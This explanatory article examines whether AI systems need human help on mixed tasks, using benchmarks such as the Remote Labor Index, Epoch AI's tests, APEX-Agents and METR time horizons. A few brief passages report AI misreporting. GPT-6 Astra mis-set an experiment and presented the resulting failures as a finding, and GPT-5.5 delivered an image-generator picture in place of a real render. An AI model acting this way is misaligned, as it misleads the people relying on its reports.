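# Does AI Still Need a Human in the Loop on Mixed Tasks, and What Does That Say About General Capability?

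## What does it mean to say that AI needs a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who specifies, steers, checks, repairs or approves an AI system's work before it counts as done. Language models and agents (programs that let a model operate a computer over many steps) now write software and prove theorems, but on many ordinary jobs they have been most useful when working with a person. Some people conclude that these systems are productivity aids and not generally capable. Others regard the person's presence as weak evidence about what the systems can do. Much of the disagreement is about what the person does and what "needs" means.

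### A floor plan, step by step

A client has a scanned cadastral plan (a property drawing of the kind that land registries keep), photographs of the site and some measurements. The client wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, a few options for the furniture, and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. The job is one of 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what a human professional and three AI models made of it. Someone doing the work would go through roughly these steps:

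1. Read the scan: find the walls, doors and windows, and work out the scale.
2. Compare the drawing with the measurements and photographs, and decide which to trust where they disagree.
3. Draw the plan to scale in drafting software.
4. Arrange the furniture so that doors open and people can get past.
5. Build a three-dimensional model of the bathroom from the plan.
6. Give the model materials and lighting, and render it.
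7. Check that plan, model and renders all show the same room, and hand over files that the client can open.

The models did some of these steps better than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it delivered with it was untextured and misshapen. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but the Center still judged that no client would accept the result as finished work. Both models have since had successors. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the Index's projects.

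A job like this is a *mixed task*. It has several kinds of step, some of which AI does well and some badly, and the client judges it by the final result. One bad step can therefore spoil the whole job. For example, a floor plan with one wall in the wrong place is wrong even if the renders look good.

### Working alone and working together

*Autonomous performance* is what a system achieves without human help between the initial brief and the final result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this. Each agent got a written brief, the input files and an instruction not to ask questions. Human evaluators then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's work. The *automation rate* is the share of jobs that pass.

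Help from other software does not count against autonomy. In its later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that reviewed the model's output as a demanding client would. All of this is part of the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

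However, autonomy in this sense begins only after people have settled what the job is. Mazeika and colleagues took each brief from the professional who had done the work, so that the brief and files would contain everything needed, and they went back to the freelancers when materials were missing. They also excluded work that requires talking to a client or being part of a team. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue that the tasks in the Index and two comparable tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply end-to-end automation of a profession.

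*Assisted performance* is what a person and an AI system achieve together on the same task. Two subtractions turn it into something informative:

- uplift = assisted performance − what the person achieves without AI
- human contribution = assisted performance − what the AI achieves without the person

In an invented example, clients accept 90 of 100 floor plans from a professional working alone, 20 from an AI system working alone, and 95 from the two together. The uplift is 5 plans (95 minus 90) and the human contribution is 75 (95 minus 20). If a better model gets 94 accepted alone and the pair still gets 95, the human contribution falls to 1, but measuring only assisted work would not reveal the change.

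*Augmentation* means that AI helps a person do a task, and *automation* means that AI does the task in the person's place. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by whether the output needs editing. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of model outputs on text-based job tasks, scoring each from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean that someone must redo most or all of the work. Scores of 4 to 6 mean "useful with edits", which the study classes as augmentation. Scores of 7 or higher mean that the output is usable as delivered, which the study counts as potential automation. The rule is clear but blunt, because it puts a report with one wrong date in the same category as a report that needs half its pages rewritten.

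### What the person may be doing

The 2025 Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* distinguished people who instruct an AI system, people who take over at key moments, and people who review the finished work. A somewhat finer division is more useful here.

| Role | In the floor-plan job |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The client decides to redo the bathroom and explains what the drawings are for. |
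| Supplying context | The client sends the files and mentions that one wall on the scan no longer exists. |
| Steering | Someone looks at a half-finished layout and asks for a shower in place of the bath. |
| Checking | Someone compares the finished plan with the measurements. |
| Repairing | Someone redraws a wall that the system put in the wrong place. |
| Approving | Someone signs the drawings and takes responsibility for them. |

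Needing a person to set the goal is hardly evidence about a system's capability, because a human freelancer needs a client too. The same is true of needing a person to supply context, as long as a competent newcomer would have needed the same information. But if the photograph that shows the missing wall was already in the folder and the agent ignored it, the person who points it out is correcting an error.

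Steering can reveal a preference that nobody had stated, as when a client asks for a shower. It can also expose a fault in the system, as when a client has to explain for the third time that the door opens inwards.

The significance of a human check depends on what the checker finds and what happens next. Publishers edit even good authors, so the mere existence of a checker proves little. If the checker only accepts or rejects the work, as the Index's evaluators do, the performance is still autonomous, but it becomes assisted once the checker sends the work back with comments. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not verify their own work and fix the mistakes, especially in architecture, game development and web development. The Center for AI Safety found that its AI reviewer improved the results, so some checking can move from a person into the scaffold. But when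 the Center tried an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom render, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and agents are still weakest at this sort of computer work.

Repair is the most revealing of the six, because a person is then doing a step that the system was supposed to do but got wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of their research group, Epoch AI. The two best models averaged a *rubric score* of 65%, meaning that their output met 65% of the listed quality criteria. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer,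 then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone has to recognise the flaw in the set-up and rerun the experiment, because editing the write-up would not fix it.

A requirement for human approval is often the weakest evidence that an AI can't do a task itself. Operator, a web agent that OpenAI demonstrated in early 2025, could book a restaurant table or buy concert tickets, but it handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, as Axios reported. Typing in a card number is about the easiest step in buying a ticket. Operator handed that step over because the information was sensitive.

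### Three readings of "needs"

On the capability reading, "AI needs a human on this job" means that the system *cannot do the job*, so without the person the result fails nearly every time. Even then, what the system can do depends on its scaffold. The computer-use agents in the Index's 2025 tests had one hour per session by default, while the Center's later set-up allowed a full day and a graphics processor where the task required one. Failure under the earlier conditions does not show that an agent would fail under the later ones.

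It can also mean that the system *can do the job, but not reliably or cheaply enough*. Hong and colleagues describe a case where reliability is the problem. They dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has now partly automated that step.

A little arithmetic shows how a person can stay on such a job for a long time. Let a professional charge *H* for it, let an AI attempt cost *a* and a human check cost *c*, and let *p* be the chance that the attempt is acceptable. Assume that the check catches every failure and that the professional then does the job from scratch. Trying the AI first costs, on average,

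*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

which is less than *H* whenever *p* is greater than (*a* + *c*)/*H*. Take $200 for *H*, the median price of a project in the Index, and $50 for *a*, the Center's default budget per project, and assume $15 for the check. The threshold is then 32.5%. A firm would save money by sending every such job to a system that fails on almost two thirds of them, and its staff would check all the attempts and redo the failures. If *p* rose to 95%, they would redo only one job in twenty. They would still check every one, because nobody knows in advance which one is bad.

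Finally, the sentence can mean that the system *can do the job, but law, liability or preference requires a responsible person*. In many places only a licensed architect may sign certain building drawings, however good the drawings are. Some clients want a human to telephone when something goes wrong. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or argue against using AI to intercept incoming missiles, where there may be no time for a person to act. Under this responsibility reading, the demand for a human depends on the stakes and the time available, and a more skilful system would not necessarily remove it.

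The three situations can look identical from the outside because each involves a person working with an AI system. An experimenter can tell them apart by removing the person and having someone judge the results. If almost all the results fail, the capability reading is right for that job. If a minority fail, or good ones cost too much, the problem is reliability or cost. If the results are as good as before but nobody is allowed to use them, the requirement comes from outside the system. A job can also fit two readings. For example, an architect's signature on an AI-made floor plan may satisfy a legal duty and also guard against a misplaced wall.

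### From bundles of tasks to an argument about generality

The practice of analysing a job as a set of tasks comes from labour economics, where David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed it in 2003. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which programmers can write down as explicit rules, and complement people in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. On this view, a computer's effect on a job depends on the mix of tasks in it, and usually the computer does some of them while people do the rest.

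Software companies carried that picture over to language models. Up to 2025, "copilot" was a common name for AI products, after GitHub's 2021 programming assistant. The name implies that the person is in charge and the software helps. A Salesforce executive wrote in 2024 that humans did not always do the work themselves but still directed it. In early 2025, Anthropic told Axios that 57% of the use of its models was augmentation and 43% was automation. Such figures partly reflect the products of the time, since a chatbot does nothing until someone types a request.

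From there it is a short step to an argument about the systems themselves. A *general-capability claim* is a claim that a system can do most of the intellectual or economic work that people do. The argument against making such a claim for current AI runs as follows:

1. On mixed tasks, current AI systems succeed mainly with human help.
2. A generally capable system would do such tasks alone.
3. Therefore, current AI systems are not generally capable.

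The first premise is factual. For the conclusion to follow, it has to mean that the systems would mostly fail without human help, not just that people are usually present. Hong (2026) provides recent evidence for this premise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where none of six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The second premise is about what "generally capable" means, and published definitions of general AI treat human help differently. "Help" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument, which can't start with people redrawing walls and end with people signing drawings.

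One can accept something close to the first premise without accepting the conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were far from able to handle the varied demands of remote work on their own. In the same paper, they argued that current AI already has general cognitive skills, unlike the task-specific electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but could not do the jobs those people took next.

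## How much mixed work does AI finish without help?

To test the claim that AI succeeds on mixed tasks mainly with human help, researchers give a system a realistic job, leave it alone, and have a person (or, in one case, another AI system) judge whether the result is acceptable. Four groups have done roughly this, and the share of tasks completed ranged from none to about three quarters. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks and in the standards for acceptable work.

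### Whole projects for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to ordinary commissioned work, since most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 people on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They began with 550 projects, discarded the unsuitable ones and added a small number from other sources. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The mean was higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few projects had taken more than 100.

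The Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories, which affects what its scores can mean. Mazeika and colleagues dropped physical work (such as local photography), work whose results take time to appear (such as search-engine optimisation), and work that a judge could not easily inspect in a web viewer (such as back-end programming). Brand and Burnham point out that the need to see or hear the output tilts the Index towards multimedia. One public project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another asks for an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for a given list of instruments, which took 30 hours. Coding, research and writing, where language models already do relatively well, make up less of the Index than of earlier tests.

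Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is worse, as good or better. A comparison takes them 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The team also audited every result that evaluators had passed, which is better evidence that the score is reliable. The audit guards against false passes, but not against good work that evaluators wrongly rejected.

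In the first round, in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which finished six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished two. Manus's six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

Many of the failures were basic. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, with some deliverables having more than one fault. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and renderings of a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and other images, report writing, and code for interactive charts.

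### From 6 projects to 99

For months, the share of projects that AI agents finished without help hardly changed. In June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that even the best agents finished less than 5% of projects. That figure was out of date by early July, when Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, put the best rate at 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety gives it as 15.8%, a difference of less than one project.

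| Model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last row is the figure Hinchcliffe relays, which Anthropic reported for its own model. By that figure, the best rate has risen more than sixteenfold in just over a year, but about three projects in five still fail.

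With 240 projects, the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck. The eighteen-project gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is harder to put down to chance.

A higher score may not reflect a better model, because the conditions also changed. The first agents had an hour for everything and used computers that, according to Brand and Burnham, came without much of the relevant software. By July, each agent had a full day, a desktop well stocked with software, and the AI critic. Each also ran inside its developer's own coding agent (Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's), which the Center had modified so that it could take screenshots, click and type. The Center also raised its usual $50 spending cap to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text.

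Two comparisons suggest that better models account for a good part of the rise. Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, although the team told Brand and Burnham that it was tested with a much longer time limit and more software already in place. In July, three models worked under broadly the same conditions, and Fable 5 finished more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had a larger budget, which makes the comparison slightly less even, but the Center chose its caps so that most projects would not reach them. The critic offsets the agents' tendency to overrate their own work, but its share of the rise is harder to estimate because the Center did not quantify the improvement.

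Even under the July conditions, the results may understate what the models could do. The test computers used Linux, which cannot run Photoshop or Fusion 360, so agents had to work with free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD, a restriction that a human designer would not usually accept.

Better models' work is also harder to judge because their failures look more like successes. One client wanted the emerald-cut stone in an existing engagement ring replaced with a marquise cut. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone looked crude up close, and the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional.

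The Center's automated judge passed too many projects by the newer models. The Center had tuned it on four older models, setting a single threshold so that its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. At that threshold, it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators passed 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, its pass rate was almost three times the human evaluators' rate. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect). An AI judge may therefore be able to tell which of two models is better but be badly wrong about how many jobs either can finish. The critic in the scaffold is also an AI agent, acting as a client, and it presumably misses some of the same faults.

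When the Center grouped the Index's projects by how long they had taken the professional, the agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. In coding, agents do fail more often on longer tasks, and the idea of a time horizon depends on that pattern. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but models still can't do it, while a model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Length is therefore a poor basis for deciding which jobs to give to an agent and which to keep for people.

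### Most of the criteria and none of the tasks

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Unlike a finished product that a client buys from a stranger on Upwork, this work had to fit what the organisation already does. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, along with about as much background as a new employee would receive. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

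Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with the 65% average described earlier. That average doesn't show what share of the tasks the models completed or how close they are to automation, because very different results could produce it. With seven perfect results and four nearly worthless ones, Epoch could hand over seven of the 11 tasks right away. If all 11 results each missed about a third of what Epoch wanted, it could hand over none. The actual results were closer to the second case, since Hong and colleagues would have sent back or revised every one.

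The criteria also differ in difficulty. In research design, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The models get rubric credit for the directions, but an employer who wants an experiment can't do much with them. In graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from but still put too much into its chart for it to communicate anything well, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment drew a clean, simple one. Most of the designer's job is deciding what the chart is for and what to leave out, and someone would still have to do that to fix the crowded version.

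A test of sales work shows the same gap between criteria and completion. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that the software company Rox ran 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most of the leading models averaged between 85% and 91%, but they fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Ten of the 49 models never fully completed a task. Rox has a commercial interest in the subject, but its results still show how a model can average near 90% and fully complete only 30% of tasks when most of its work has something missing.

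AI can meet Epoch's standard on some tasks, since staff already leave part of their basic chart-making to it. Epoch dropped that task from the test. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing on the ones that remain, even as AI takes over a growing share of Epoch's actual work. The 65% applies only to the tasks that were still difficult in October, not to Epoch's whole workload.

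In February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task he gave it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he required the final product to be good enough that he would want to use it. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, moved part of the article to Substack but handled the footnotes badly. Ho gave a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole task by the end of 2026, though very slowly, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028. Another task allowed two rounds of comments, so its result would count as assisted performance.

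The models that fell short in Hong's November retest included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and people who do a job may judge work in it more strictly than most employers would. A new hire would also get feedback on a first attempt and a chance to fix it, which a test of unaided work can't allow.

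### Work that comes out as text

Success rates are much higher when the output is mainly text. Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They gathered 12,078 written examples of 6,648 such tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 respond to each example. People with experience of the job confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated the responses on the nine-point scale.

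Across all models, 60% of the responses were usable as delivered, meaning they scored at least 7, the score for minimally sufficient work. A smaller share, 49.7%, scored 8 or more, which means they were at least as good as an average worker's. Only 27% were better than an average worker's.

Longer tasks were slightly harder. Mertens and colleagues fitted a model in which

log-odds of success = constant − 0.27 × log₁₀(task duration)

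where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 60% success rate has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Making the task ten times as long takes away 0.27 and leaves 0.14, which corresponds to a success rate of about 53%. Most of the tasks take people between one and ten hours, so over that range the drop is only about 7 percentage points. In roughly half of the occupational groups, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relation to length at all.

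Mertens and colleagues found that success rates improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, which suggests automation would arrive more like a rising tide than what they call a crashing wave. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply with task length, and each new generation of models suddenly succeeds on a band of tasks that defeated the last one. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to above 70%. If the trend continues, success rates at the minimal standard would reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. The team regards that as a fast scenario because it assumes progress does not slow down.

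Among the occupational groups, "Installation, Maintenance, and Repair" has the highest success rate, 69.0%, and legal work has the lowest, 49.8%. The study was restricted to text and left out purely physical activities, so the repair figure covers only the parts of the job that can be put in writing. A repair technician's day is a mixed task in which those parts may be small, so a high success rate on them is little evidence that AI can complete a repair.

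The study's 60% average includes small and old models, and the newest model dates from the third quarter of 2025, so current systems would probably do better. But the average may overstate how well AI does on work in general, because GPT-4 filtered the tasks for ones a language model seemed likely to help with. The study also has only about one rating per response, whereas each project in the Remote Labor Index has three evaluators and a professional's finished work for comparison.

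About 90% of the tasks in APEX-Agents also end in a text answer. Mercor, a company that works with professionals to write tasks for AI models, created the test, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one typical task described by Brand and Burnham, a banker has to work out the present value of what shareholders would receive if a company turned itself into a real estate investment trust. In another, a lawyer has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The agent has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also holds duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers. The tasks take an expert two hours on average. An AI judge checks the agent's output against a list of facts.

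In February 2026 the top score was 30%, from Opus 4.6. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, each with a margin of error of just under 5 points. Mercor had issued version 1.1 of the tasks between those dates, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. The February score may also have understated the models' ability. Brand and Burnham suspected that the scaffold hindered the agents, because they had to manage 79 tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary Python programs that the models already knew how to use.

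An AI judge is more defensible here than in the Remote Labor Index because it can compare a stated value or legal conclusion with a list of facts, without having to open and navigate a 3D model. But the list covers only part of what a law firm partner looks for. A memo can reach the right conclusion about the data breach and still be too long for the client, or leave out a caution that an experienced lawyer would add. On the other hand, the tasks may be harder than typical work, since Mercor's reviewers used language models to increase their difficulty.

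### Why the figures are so far apart

| Test | Typical output | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Human evaluators find the work at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% for Fable 5, 41.3% for Fable 5.2 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Reports, charts, data tools, research plans | Epoch would accept the work from an employee | 65% of criteria, but no task up to standard |
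| MIT FutureTech | Text | An experienced worker thinks a manager would use it without edits | 60% across 41 models released up to 2025 |
| APEX-Agents | Mostly text answers | An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric | 75.5% for Sonnet 5.5 |

The Remote Labor Index's longer projects probably explain little of why its figures are lower. The two studies that looked at task length within their own data found that it made little difference. Under the MIT formula, going from a task of an hour and a half to one of 29 hours would lower a 70% success rate to about 62%, whereas the best agent on the Index scored 2.5% in October 2025.

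The age of the models does not explain that gap either. The newest systems in the MIT study and the first systems on the Index came out around the same time in 2025, yet the best scored above 70% in the study and below 3% on the Index. The pass standards do differ, and the Index's is closer to an average worker's quality than to minimal sufficiency. But even when Mertens and colleagues counted only responses better than an average worker's, the rate was 27%. The one-hour limit and missing software must have held the early agents back somewhat on the Index, though Opus 4.5 did little better once the team had relaxed both.

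Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the work itself. A typical MIT task requires one piece of writing. A typical Index project requires a package of files in several formats, and the files have to be consistent with one another, open in the client's software and look or sound right. The failures that evaluators recorded in 2025, such as missing components and a house that changed between views, hardly arise in a reply to a customer's email.

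Scores vary by field, even among professional tasks that mostly end in documents. Mercor runs a separate accounting test in which agents must use accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. Opus 5.5 led that test with 61.8%, about 12 points below its score in banking, consulting and law.

The pass standard matters most when comparing APEX-Agents with Epoch's test, because Fable 5.1 was tested on both. It scored 68.6% on APEX-Agents and met 65% of Epoch's criteria. But when Epoch's staff judged whether they would accept the work from a colleague, they rejected it on every task. If Mercor had asked partners in law firms and banks to make the same judgment, they might have accepted well under 68.6% of the answers.

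At the end of 2026, Fable 5.2 met the Index's standard on two in five projects but did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. This may be partly because the freelance briefs gave complete instructions, whereas Epoch left its models to work out which experiment would be informative, or how much a reader can take in from one chart. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis and fell short on tasks that called for broader judgment.

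## Where does AI already work largely alone, and what do people still do there?

The strongest evidence against the view that AI is only an aid comes from well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, where Epoch's leading models also did best. In software, AI research and mathematics, AI systems now finish jobs alone that would take a skilled person hours or days. People still contribute in all three fields, mostly by picking the problem, deciding what would count as a solution, and judging results that no program can score. They rarely have to fix the output by hand, as someone might redraw a wall on a floor plan.

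### Software tasks that take a person a day or more

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
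2. The model, inside a scaffold, attempts each task six times with no human help.
3. A program scores the attempts, and human reviewers examine any that may have cheated the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

where *a* reflects how strong the model is and *b* how fast its success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is shorter by 1.39/*b* doublings. Take an invented model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours and a *b* of 0.6. Its 80% time horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter, which is about two hours. An employer who could accept one failure in five would give it two-hour tasks, not ten-hour ones.

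MIT FutureTech fitted the same kind of curve to text-based work, but success fell so slowly as tasks got longer that raising a model's success rate from 60% to 70% would lengthen its time horizon more than fortyfold. A time horizon means very little for work like that, or for the Remote Labor Index, where success doesn't fall with task length at all.

In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. METR (2026) had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little over threefold a year. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually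 match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours, though agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The success rate is an average, and a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency helps people who delegate work, because they can learn which tasks not to hand over.

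The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For recent models, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold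 increases.

Nobody helps the model during these tests, so they measure autonomous performance. People wrote the tasks beforehand and made them self-contained, with clear criteria for success. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, not just the parts a program can score.

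### Judging what a program can't score

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

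The designs are getting better, though. METR rates those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR, because otherwise the two findings would conflict. The trend is also hard to measure because there is no program to score the work, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain hard to measure.

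An earlier test suggests what goes wrong. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Designing an evaluation consists largely of such choices, so a model can be an excellent programmer and still design a test that isn't worth running.

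### What researchers hand over at OpenAI

Unlike METR, which writes its own tasks, OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete the tasks its researchers delegate to them. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

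Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. A researcher could therefore leave the monitoring to an agent most of the time, but three in four attempts at the serving code would fail without a person's help.

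Researchers choose what to delegate, so these success rates don't represent AI research as a whole. OpenAI cautioned, according to EconoTimes, that those choices may have changed between March and October. Researchers probably gave agents harder work as the models improved, which would make the rise understate the progress. They probably also learned which tasks agents handle well and delegated more of those, which would make it overstate the progress.

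People also intervened in much of the work that succeeded. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Some researchers may have intervened because they changed their minds, not because the agent made a mistake. But OpenAI interprets the result as a sign that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. The figure is rough, because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

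These rates imply a much shorter time horizon than METR's tests do. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% time horizon on delegated work is around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even wider gap at 80% success. It estimates METR-style time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implies for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's implies.

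Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and they take longer than an employee who knows the code. Naam also discusses the objection that researchers sometimes assign impossible tasks. Neither point seems likely to explain a 33-fold difference. The more natural explanation is that everyday research has vaguer goals and more hidden context than a benchmark, so a METR time horizon is a poor guide to how long an employee can leave an agent alone.

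### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

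Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions targeted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not find the case conclusive.

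If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than a twofold speed-up. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Progress in capabilities comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose that each contributes one unit of growth. To double the total from two units to four without extra growth in computing power, algorithms must contribute three units, so they must improve three times as fast. With other plausible shares, the multiple is between two and three.
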